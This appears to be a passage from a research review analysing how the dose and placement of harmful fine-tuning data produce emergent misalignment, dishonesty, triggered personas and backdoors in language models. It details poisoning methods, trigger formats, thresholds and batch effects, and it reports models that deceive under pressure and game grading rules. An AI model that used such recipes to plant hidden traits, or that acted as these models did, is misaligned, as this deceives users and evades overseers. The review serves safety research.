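Answers within the training domain worsened at a lower share of bad data than answers on other topics did. At 50% obviously wrong data, the judge rated about 10% of finance answers and 6% of legal answers as dangerous, while the evil rate on other topics was still zero. A model can evidently learn to answer badly in its training domain without also doing so elsewhere. The coding models never developed broad misalignment, but at 90% insecure code, almost half of their coding answers were poor or dangerous.

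Where the measured rate was zero, the true rate may be higher. The evil rates match fractions of about 40 answers (22.5% is 9 out of 40, for instance), so the 2.3% in law is probably a single answer. With 40 answers, a true rate of 7% would still produce a zero about one time in twenty. Ouyang and colleagues also tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. This hides bad answers that a model gives only occasionally, and may be one reason they found no misalignment with 50% harmful data when Wang and colleagues had found it with 25%.

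### Three readings of the same threshold

Both teams used only datasets of 6,000 examples, so each of these thresholds could reflect the share of wrong examples, their number, or the point at which too few correct ones remain. For health advice, testing a set of 60,000 answers with 1,500 wrong ones would help distinguish these explanations. Misalignment should appear in that set, at a share of 2.5%, if the threshold depends on the number of wrong answers, but should require 15,000 wrong answers if it depends on their share.

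The last step in the table, from 75% to 90%, weakly suggests that correct examples restrain the trait. The number of wrong examples grows by only a fifth, from 4,500 to 5,400, while the number of correct ones falls from 1,500 to 600. Yet with obvious errors the evil rate more than doubles in finance, and in law it rises from about one answer to about eleven. If only the number of wrong examples mattered, the response would have to be very steep at that point, so the jump is easier to explain if the loss of correct examples also contributes. Clean examples can have a large effect, as Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment produced by insecure code by later training on about 120 of them. But some backdoors also go from failure to success over a narrow range of poisoned-example counts, so a steep response is still possible.

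### Dishonesty from a hundred bad answers

Studies of dishonesty report effects at much lower shares. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical advice to 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for one epoch. They express the dose as a percentage of the clean data, so "1%" means 100 wrong answers added to 10,000 clean examples.

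Their main test is a benchmark called MASK. It first asks a model about a fact in a neutral way, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example by having it sell a product that it has been told contains harmful substances. The honesty score is the percentage of cases in which the model sticks to what it believes. These are the Llama results on the part of the benchmark that supplies the relevant facts:

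| Wrong answers added | Share of the whole set | Honesty score | Change from clean-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.8 | |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.4 | −12.4 |
| 200 | 2.0% | 43.1 | −19.7 |
| 500 | 4.8% | 44.2 | −18.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 39.4 | −23.4 |
| 2,000 | 16.7% | 33.9 | −28.8 |
| 3,000 | 23.1% | 35.8 | −27.0 |

This pattern is the reverse of GPT-4o's, where no effect appeared until the dose was large. Here the first 100 wrong answers account for 43% of the biggest fall. The scores match fractions of 274 questions, so each has a sampling error of about three points. A 12-point fall is more than chance would usually produce, but the small differences between neighbouring rows are probably noise.

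With 100 wrong answers in the mix (1%), the Llama model was less honest than the version trained only on clean instructions but slightly more honest than the original. It scored 50.4, compared with 62.8 for the clean-only version and 47.8 for the original. The paper's text reports an 8% decline from the original at this dose, but its table shows an increase. Qwen was more sensitive, scoring 25% (about 15 points) below its original model and more than 30% below its clean-only version.

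In these runs, all the clean examples stay in the set, and adding 100 examples lengthens training by only 1%, so neither a loss of clean data nor extra training can explain the fall. But the number and share of wrong answers still rise together. Separating them would require repeating the experiment with a different number of clean examples, such as 100,000.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four larger models, with 27 to 235 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean data fixed and added between 1% and 50% wrong medical advice. They report only shares, but they follow the earlier study's settings, which would make 1% about 100 examples. Dishonesty rose with the dose in all four models. At 1%, it was about 30 percentage points above the original model's level in Qwen3-235B and about 24 points above in Seed-OSS-36B.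 This is not an independent replication, because the team overlaps with the earlier study's team and both work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

Those increases are measured from the original models, not from versions trained only on clean data. Clean training alone moved the smaller Llama's score by 15 points, so some of the 30-point increase could come from fine-tuning itself. Alternatively, if clean training made these models more honest too, the effect of the wrong answers could be larger than 30 points.

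Hu, Wang and colleagues also tested a more lifelike source of bad data by simulating conversations between a Llama assistant and users seeking therapy. Some users were biased, meaning they rewarded answers that supported a harmful wish, such as returning to drink. The researchers then trained the assistant on the 10,000 conversations that users had rated highest. On a separate test, its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20% and 36.5% when all were biased. The first increase is small, and the rate at 20% was lower than at 10%. The share of biased conversations in the training data may also differ from the share of biased users, because selecting by rating can keep more or fewer of those conversations.

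### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The harmful examples in the experiments described so far are visibly wrong, but a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection with it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model trains on the numbers and afterwards names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

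This kind of transfer seems to need a very high share of biased data. Schrodi and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from an unbiased source. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) varied the share in smaller steps for four animals, keeping the total at 10,000 examples. They replaced some of the biased numbers with either random numbers or numbers from the same model without the instruction. In both cases, the students' preference grew as the biased share increased.

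Replacing a quarter of a 10,000-example set leaves 7,500 biased examples, far more than the 100 wrong medical answers that lowered honesty in Llama. This doesn't prove that the share of biased examples determines the effect, because replacing them also reduces their number, which matters here too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), every example came from a biased teacher, so the share was always 100%, yet students picked up more of the preference when they had more unique examples. Repeating a small set many times did not make up for the missing examples. Share alone therefore cannot determine how strongly students pick up this trait, although the experiment had no clean examples and can't show how much they would weaken it.

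### Why the thresholds differ

The measured threshold can depend on the choice of test. Hu, Wang and colleagues found a threshold of 1% on MASK, but the same models and data gave a threshold of 30%, or perhaps none, on DeceptionBench, which checks for answers that contradict the model's own written reasoning. After training on clean data alone, the Llama model deceived in 25.7% of DeceptionBench cases. Mixtures with up to 20% wrong medical advice produced no clear increase. The rate reached 30.6% with 30% wrong advice, but was only 26.7% with 50%.

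The format of the test questions can matter as much. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) found substantial damage at a 10% harmful share in Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images and text. In the strongest fine-tuning setting, the model's misalignment score was about 71 on tests that included images and 41 on text-only tests. A text-only evaluation would presumably have put the threshold higher.

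Questions that resemble the training data also bring out more misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts tended to get more "evil" answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. About ten of the 44 prompts used by Wang and colleagues concern health, which may have lowered the threshold they found for the model trained on wrong health advice, compared with code. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can score zero for misalignment on general questions and still be conditionally misaligned.

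The subject of the bad data matters too. Even when every example was bad, GPT-4o became less misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on wrong advice. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they produced the code data and partly to the model's tendency to answer in code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. An effect with a lower maximum will also need a larger share of bad data before a test can detect it. The choice of examples within one subject may matter as much. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on 5% of the harmful data produced 20% to 60% misaligned answers, depending on which 5% the researchers selected.

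The clean data also differs between the studies. In the GPT-4o experiments, the clean examples are correct answers to the same sort of question, so they contradict the bad ones. In the dishonesty studies, the clean instruction data covers other subjects, so it does not contradict the wrong medical answers. This could explain why 100 wrong answers among 10,000 clean examples had an effect in the dishonesty studies, while in the GPT-4o experiments 1,500 among 6,000 had no effect on the evil rate in finance or law.

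Other results fit this explanation less well. *Activation Oracles*, a 2025 paper on interpreting models' internal activity, describes six models trained on half harmful advice and half general chat. The chat did not contradict the advice, yet five of the models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, reached 18%. In an experiment reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), general chat from the same source lowered misalignment only slightly, and the subject of the harmful advice had a much larger effect.

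Results can differ even between two clean sets of general instructions. On DeceptionBench, Qwen2.5-7B trained on Hu, Wang and colleagues' main clean set deceived in 18.9% of cases, which rose to 22.8% with 2% wrong advice and to 26.3% with 20%. With a different clean set, the rate was 25.2% before any wrong advice was added, and none of the six mixtures, from 2% to 50% wrong advice, exceeded 25.5%. Honesty on MASK still fell at 2% with that second set. The apparent 2% threshold for deception in Qwen therefore depends heavily on the first clean set's low starting rate.

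### Misaligned answers from harmless data

In a backdoor experiment, the researcher can use the same prompt without the trigger as a control. A broad trait has no trigger to remove, so to attribute a few per cent of bad answers to the harmful examples, the researcher has to know how many the model would have given after training on harmless data instead.

In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) show that the rate of misaligned answers can be well above zero even after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 statements of unpopular but innocent taste in things like art, music and colours. On standard questions for emergent misalignment, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. They trained another copy on 200 factual and harmless answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples,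 and 47 of its 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) counted as misaligned. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.0% from an earlier study that trained on insecure code.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge and the scoring cutoff. Gupta and colleagues had judge models rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and counted low ratings as misaligned. When they rescored the same answers from the unpopular-taste model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a rating of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting ratings of exactly 30 raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Averaging over the judge's possible ratings, instead of taking the most likely one, removed this sensitivity to the cutoff, but differences between judges remain. A 3% rate in one study and a 6% rate in another may therefore reflect no difference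 between the models.

This is less of a problem for the GPT-4o results. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader and found no misalignment after training on correct advice or secure code, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the misalignment at 25% wrong health advice. The evil rates of 2.3% to 9.5% at a 75% share are harder to interpret because they lie in or near the range that harmless data produced in Llama, although GPT-4o may well have a lower baseline.

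The problem is most serious for the dishonesty results at 1%. On a part of MASK that deals with statistics, training on clean instructions alone cut the Llama model's honesty score from 70.8 to 29.2, a larger change than any dose of wrong advice produced on any part of the benchmark. Adding 100 wrong medical answers left the score at 29.2. Gupta and colleagues also object that MASK relies on role-play, which makes it hard to tell a dishonest model from one that is following instructions. Comparing each mixture with clean-only training, as Hu, Wang and colleagues do in their tables, removes much of the effect of the clean data. But the 100 wrong answers also introduce a new subject and a new style, so a closer control would add 100 correct medical answers in their place.

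## Does dilution remove a trait or confine it to certain prompts?

Mixing clean data into the harmful training data mostly confines a broad trait to certain prompts. Models trained on the mixture give almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but they give many when a question resembles the harmful examples. Clean data can weaken the trait itself when the model trains on it after the harmful data, or when clean and harmful examples appear in the same context.

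Most of the evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who tested each model on standard questions and on versions of those questions containing a cue, which is a feature of the harmful examples. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. They discarded incoherent answers and those that only repeated the training task by giving a recipe or a block of code.

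### Poisonous fish recipes

In the first experiment, the clean and harmful examples look much alike. The researchers generated 3,000 poisonous recipes for fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They mixed these so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures for one epoch. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, along with a sea-related version of each.

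With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave these rates of misaligned answers on three of the questions:

| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

These percentages come from only 100 sampled answers per question, so for a single model 1.4% is probably one answer and 8.7% at most nine. The contrast is more convincing across the whole set, because sea-related versions drew more misaligned answers at every share and in both models. The same GPT-4o model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have missed the misalignment.

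The trait was less confined to certain prompts in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues summarise the rate on ordinary questions as zero for every mixture, but their detailed results show GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even at a 10% share. Such answers were more common at 30%.

Misalignment on the sea-related questions increased with the share of poisonous recipes, but the number of poisonous recipes almost certainly increased too, so the trend doesn't show which of the two caused the increase in misalignment. There were only 3,000 harmless recipes, so unless the researchers reused some, the mixtures contained at most about 333, 750 and 1,286 poisonous ones. A few hundred poisonous recipes were therefore enough for a detectable effect.

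### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The second experiment used clean data of a different kind. The harmful examples were coding requests answered with insecure code, and the clean ones were everyday requests answered helpfully by GPT-4.1. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's question) that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The questions stayed the same. For each share of insecure code, the researchers trained at least three copies of each model with different random seeds.

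| Model and test | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, coding system prompt | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, no system prompt | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, coding system prompt | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even the models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain them. Other coding cues also triggered misaligned answers, including a code template for a web application and, to a lesser extent, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

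These two tests produce very different dose curves for the same models. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers is nearly flat up to a 90% share of harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. If the two experiments are comparable, almost all of the rise happens between 90% and 100%, and misalignment seems to require nearly pure harmful data.

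Under the coding prompt, most of the rise in misaligned answers happens before the share reaches 20%. From 20% to 90%, the share grows by a factor of 4.5, but their rate grows by a factor of only 1.12 in GPT-4o and 1.39 in GPT-4.1. If GPT-4o's rate had risen in proportion to the share, it would have gone from 22.3% to about 100%. Depending on the test, the same models have a threshold above 90% or no higher than 5%.

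The flat part of the curve doesn't establish that the effect depends on the number of harmful examples rather than their share, because once a model has learned a behaviour as well as it is going to, increasing either will add little. The result does show that a threshold measured with ordinary questions depends on those questions as well as on the training data. The 25% and 75% thresholds that Wang and colleagues found for health advice and code might therefore be lower if the questions contained cues.

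### Questions that peak at a middle share

Average misalignment under the coding prompt rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but misalignment on some individual questions doesn't. On a question that offers to grant the model a single wish, whatever it takes, GPT-4o's misalignment was highest at an intermediate share and then fell. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share passed some level.

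To check whether this was noise, the researchers trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. This is decent evidence of a real decline, but it would be stronger if they had picked the question in advance, because a peak is more likely to appear by chance when looking across eight questions.

The scoring could also have contributed to the decline. A model trained on more insecure code may answer more questions with code, and the researchers discarded those answers. The rate at a 90% share could then be based on fewer and less typical answers than the rate at 50%. Whatever the cause, a study that used only this question would have reported that more harmful data made the model safer over part of the range.

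### Clean data after the harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on the insecure code first and the clean conversations afterwards, as a developer might to repair a misaligned model. In separate runs, they used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clean examples, which is 25, 250 or 2,500 further training steps at a batch size of 4.

Misalignment fell as the clean data increased, with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 clean examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on ordinary questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt. The researchers describe the second rate as ten times the first, but these figures make it about four times. Each rate is based on 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from three models), so 0.41% is about ten answers and 0.1% about two. The misaligned answers under the coding prompt came from only two of the eight questions, so the evidence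 that any misalignment survived in GPT-4o is weak.

Other runs, however, support the idea that dilution confines the trait to certain prompts. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after 10,000 clean examples, but still gave some under the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so even after about 43,000. The pattern was the same when the clean conversations were replaced with Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions.

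The order of training affected misalignment much more than the share of harmful data did. The insecure code set contains about 6,000 examples, so adding 10,000 clean ones leaves a harmful share of about 37%. GPT-4o trained on the two sets in sequence had a misalignment rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% when the data was shuffled together at a 20% harmful share.

Souly and colleagues found the same difference with backdoors. Anyone reporting the share of harmful examples therefore also needs to report the order of the data, at least when those examples come in one block.

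### A persona from 90 examples

A broad trait can also come from very few examples if they carry a trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, introduced a dataset with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, is harmless by itself. All 90 questions ask for the answer in a distinctive format, which acts as the trigger. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and maths problems with no trigger, so the 90 questions make up 2.9% of the dataset.

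Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on this data. With the trigger, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. They behaved normally without it. None of the 90 examples recommends harming anyone, so the misaligned answers must come from what the models already associated with the person the facts describe.

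The count of 90 is close to the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, and the 2.9% share of the data is far below the shares at which GPT-4o became misaligned on ordinary questions. But one mixture at one size can't establish whether a persona behind a trigger depends on a fixed number of examples, as a simple backdoor does. Testing this would require keeping the 90 examples and raising the clean data from 3,000 to, say, 300,000.

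The figure of 90 also understates the training, because the models went through the data seven times. That made 630 exposures to persona examples over about 1,545 steps, with 14 examples per batch. The trait was also much weaker than a successful backdoor, since most triggered answers to the question about the model's name did not mention Hitler.

The trait's measured strength depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. A system prompt asking the model to be funny when roleplaying raised the rate of claiming to be Hitler from 31% to 69%, while another system prompt lowered it to zero. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19% across system prompts. The weights were the same throughout, so no single percentage describes how strongly 90 examples instilled the trait.

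Changing one line of the training prompts had an even larger effect. In a separate set of models, the researchers kept the number of examples, their share and the number of training steps the same, but added a system prompt to every training example telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This technique, called inoculation prompting, accounts for the odd answers so that the model won't adopt the behaviour more generally. In nine of ten models, it almost eliminated claims to be Hitler when no system prompt was present, even with the original formatting trigger. When the researchers restored the system prompt, those nine models made the claim nearly every time.

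### Is the clean data what confines the trait?

In the persona experiment, the 3,000 clean examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, and this may be why it learns to keep the persona separate. A direct test would be to train a model on the 90 triggered examples alone and look for the persona in its answers to ordinary prompts. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, ran this kind of test with bad medical advice, using a training set of 1,247 harmful examples and no clean ones. All the harmful examples had a similar formatting trigger.

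| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The models showed the trait almost only when the trigger was present, even though they were trained on no clean examples. When Saxena added clean medical answers without the trigger, misalignment rates hardly changed, staying between 0.2% and 0.5% without the trigger and between 11.8% and 21.8% with it. Saxena concludes that mixing in clean data plays no part in confining misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

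That conclusion is too strong given how little clean data was used. The medical set had only 423 clean examples, so adding all of them lowered the harmful share from 100% to about 75%. The harmful share in the persona experiment was 2.9%, and Saxena's results cannot show what happens with that much clean data. Because poisoned examples far outnumbered clean ones, there was also little to reduce the triggered behaviour.

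Without clean data, the effect of bad financial advice was harder to confine to prompts with the trigger. The three models trained on it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 6% to 16% of the time, compared with 21% to 40% when the trigger was present. With reckless sports advice, the rates were 1% to 3% without the trigger and 9% to 26% with it. Before rounding, all these rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests only 80 answers per model, but the finance models gave misaligned answers without the trigger too often for it to be noise. Adding clean data might have made such answers less frequent, but Saxena did not report that comparison.

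Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports Saxena's main point. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on insecure code, and every request said the code was for teaching. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt also mentioned preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. So harmful examples that all share a distinctive context can confine a trait even without clean examples.

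Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can reduce the model's error on harmful examples either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only in a context those examples share. Only the first kind of change increases the error on clean examples from other contexts. On this account, dilution is one of several things that favour confining the trait to the shared context.

### Clean data in the same context

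This account also suggests why so much clean data had so little effect when the prompt contained a cue. In the recipe mixtures, every fish recipe was poisonous, whether poisonous recipes made up 10% or 30% of the data. In the code mixtures, every coding answer was insecure, even when such answers made up only 5% of the data. The overall share of harmful data varied, but within the relevant context it was always 100%.

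If that is the reason, clean examples should reduce the confined trait when they appear in the same context as the harmful ones. *ContextLift* (2026) tests this as a remedy. It first reproduces the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, then adds safety examples set in contexts taken from the training data. After that, a cue produced misalignment only when it implied a request about the training subject. The remedy also worked on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes.

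*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained with an inoculation prompt, which had become a trigger for the unwanted trait. The researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the answers that followed this prompt with clean ones, leaving the questions and the total amount of training unchanged. In every setup, this weakened the trait when the prompt was present. The swap lowered both the number and the share of harmful answers, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it shows that clean answers placed after the trigger can weaken the triggered trait.

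The placement of clean data may also explain a difference between two experiments on insecure code. Wang and colleagues used secure code as the clean examples and saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions at a 75% share. Dubiński and colleagues used everyday conversations and saw almost none at 90%. Those conversations resemble the test questions, so they directly train the model to answer such questions well without changing its behaviour in coding contexts. But the studies used different questions and graders, so this is only a plausible explanation.

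### Can a trait be broad if it needs a cue?

Whether dilution has removed the broad trait depends on whether "broad" describes what the model does or when it does it. If it describes when, misalignment that appears only with prompts involving a fishing trip or a Python string could count as a narrow habit, and dilution would have removed the broad trait.

The models' misbehavior remains broad. A narrow habit learned from insecure code would be writing more insecure code, and the researchers excluded such answers from their count. The remaining misaligned answers included harmful advice, extreme views and deception, on subjects such as marriage, gender roles and world government. Likewise, a misaligned answer about how to make money at sea would go beyond anything a model could learn directly from poisonous recipes.

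The objection is stronger about when misalignment occurs. Conditional misalignment appears on fewer prompts than ordinary emergent misalignment, so dilution helps if the cue is rare. But the cues do not have to be matched as exactly as the triggers of many backdoors. In the refusal experiment by Souly and colleagues, a phrase that resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor. When Saxena reworded the formatting trigger for the Qwen model, misalignment fell from 21.8% to between 10.0% and 11.2%, still far above the rate of under 0.2% without the trigger.

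How much this matters in use depends on how often the cue comes up. Suppose 10% of the questions put to a model ask for answers in a coding format, and the model behaves like the GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code. Misaligned answers to those questions alone would make up about 2.2% of all its answers, more than five times the highest rate on the standard test. The true figure could be much lower, because real requests differ from the eight test questions. But some cues are very common. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture containing bad security advice, the cue for misalignment was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

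## Can adding clean data strengthen a trait?

Adding clean data can strengthen a trait when the poisoned examples carry a trigger and teach the trait too weakly to produce it on their own. Clarke and colleagues found this with a language switch, an old-fashioned persona and misaligned answers, and in a small image classifier. They call it homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Unlike most work on broad traits, their experiments vary the number and the share of poisoned examples separately. Neither alone predicts the strength of the trait.

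### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, so the poisoned examples have no visible connection with the trait. The researchers made these examples by instructing a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and having it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contain no German. For the clean examples, the original Qwen3-8B continued similar lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists for ten epochs, then gave them everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

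A model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists mixed in, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still never used German with anyone else. The number of poisoned lists stayed the same, while their share fell from 100% to 4.8%. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%. For the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean data to 15,000 poisoned lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%. Clean data also strengthened a preference for owls. With 10,000 poisoned lists, the preference rose by 0.4 percentage points without clean data and by 49.8 with 100,000 clean lists.

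In a second design, the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers to Michael rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at a 30% share. They fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned, even though the number of poisoned lists, their share and the exposures to them had all more than tripled. Testing only the fully poisoned set would therefore have missed the effect.

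The position of the peak is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with newly generated data, the rate at a 30% share was only 36.7%, and the highest average was 46.0%, at a 35% share. Teachers that answered in Spanish or French produced the same rise and fall, but with lower peaks.

### The same number, the same share

The Gemma runs can be compared directly. The table gives the highest rate of German answers to Michael during training, averaged over runs where there were several.

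| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Poisoned share | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 29,250 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 97,500 | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| 3,000 | 27,000 | 10% | 42.7% |
| 15,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% | 88% to 98% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 76.0% |

A 2.5% share gave 0% in the small set and 92.0% in the large one, and 15,000 poisoned lists produced no backdoor in one case and an almost perfect one in another. The backdoor also worked better in the second row than in the third, despite fewer poisoned lists and a quarter of the share. But the second row is a single run that trained for more than three times as many steps, so I wouldn't put much weight on the size of that gap.

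The last row shows that enough poison works without any clean data, at least in Gemma. The rate was 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists, 52% with 75,000 and 100% with 200,000. Qwen3-8B never exceeded 4.0% with 100,000. Clean data therefore matters only over a middle range of poison, from a few thousand lists to about 50,000 for Gemma and from about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen.

Without clean data, repeating the poisoned lists did not make up for having fewer distinct ones. Gemma stayed at 0% after fifty epochs on 15,000 poisoned lists but reached 52% after ten epochs on 75,000, although both runs had 750,000 exposures and the same number of steps.

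Having ten times as many distinct lists mattered much less with clean data. Qwen3-8B reached 84.0% after one pass over a large mixture, compared with 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs that made ten passes over a tenth as much data. Exposures and steps were nearly equal. The two comparisons use different models, which may partly explain why they disagree.

### The smallest number that works

The backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. Qwen3-8B gave no German answers after training on 400 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. With the same amount of clean data, its highest rate of German answers averaged 21% with 500 poisoned lists, 41% with 650 and 78% with 1,500. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo a similar switch, but their poisoned answers were themselves in German.

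A dose of 500 poisoned lists is close to the threshold for working. In two further sets of runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the highest rates were 30%, 0% and 0% in one set and 0% and 6% in the other.

The effect also depends on the batch size. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the same 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists produced no German in any run. With batches of 256, the three runs reached 24%, 2% and 24% German. The number of poisoned lists, their share of the data and the number of exposures to them were the same at every batch size, and the smaller batches meant more training steps. The difference was the average number of poisoned lists per batch, which rose from 0.08 at a batch size of 16 to 1.27 at 256.

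The same limit appears when clean data spreads the poison too thinly, so past some point adding more clean data weakens the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, adding 25,000 clean lists gave highest rates of 10% and 24%. Adding 200,000 gave 0% and 2%, and there was then only about one poisoned list for every three batches.

One poisoned example per batch is only a rough guide. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even when 400,000 clean lists lowered the average to 0.48 poisoned lists per batch. In contrast, 500 poisoned lists mostly failed at a higher average of 0.64, so a larger total can compensate for having fewer per batch.

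### A persona from old bird names

Homeopathic learning does not depend on a teacher model. Earlier work found that GPT-4.1 takes on a 19th-century persona after fine-tuning on archaic bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. The same data had little effect on small open models. Clarke and colleagues put "Michael" in front of each request for an archaic name. Their clean examples were other people's requests, answered with names still in use.

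After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the models showed the persona in at most 10.0% of their answers to Michael on general subjects such as immigration or banking. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma. Adding up to 1,000 clean examples made no difference, and the rate began to rise at around 3,000.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. Gemma reached only 7.7% when the researchers used 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and kept the total number of examples and the training steps the same. At most 208 of Qwen's 600 poisoned examples were distinct, because all the requests had the same wording and there were only 208 archaic names.

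In training sets of 5,000 examples, Qwen showed the persona most often when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, with average rates of 39% to 61%. Both models showed it at rates below 5% once the poisoned share reached 60%.

The judge that scored these answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted as positive and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them, and a stricter second rater accepted fewer. But even if only a quarter of the positive answers were genuine, the 77.3% rate would fall to about 19%, and the low rates without clean data would fall too.

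### Misaligned answers

For misalignment, the researchers used a dataset of small tasks in which the assistant games the stated grading rule, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. They gave each poisoned example an inoculation prompt, telling the assistant that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so all runs took the same number of steps.

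After training on 970 poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples replaced 776 of the poisoned ones, the rate was 15.7%. A fifth of the harmful data therefore raised misalignment by 11.4 percentage points over the untrained model, instead of 2.4. The rate under the assistant prompt stayed at 4.5%, so this is conditional misalignment. The effect is much smaller than with German or bird names, but it shows a broad harmful trait growing stronger when clean examples replaced harmful ones.

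The effects were larger with a misaligned teacher. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to be misaligned only when talking to Michael, then had it continue number lists for Michael (the poisoned examples) and for everyone else (the clean ones). With some mixtures of 300,000 lists, the student gave Michael misaligned answers up to 74.6% of the time. When trained on poisoned lists alone, it gave him misaligned answers 13.5% of the time, and did so about as often with other users.

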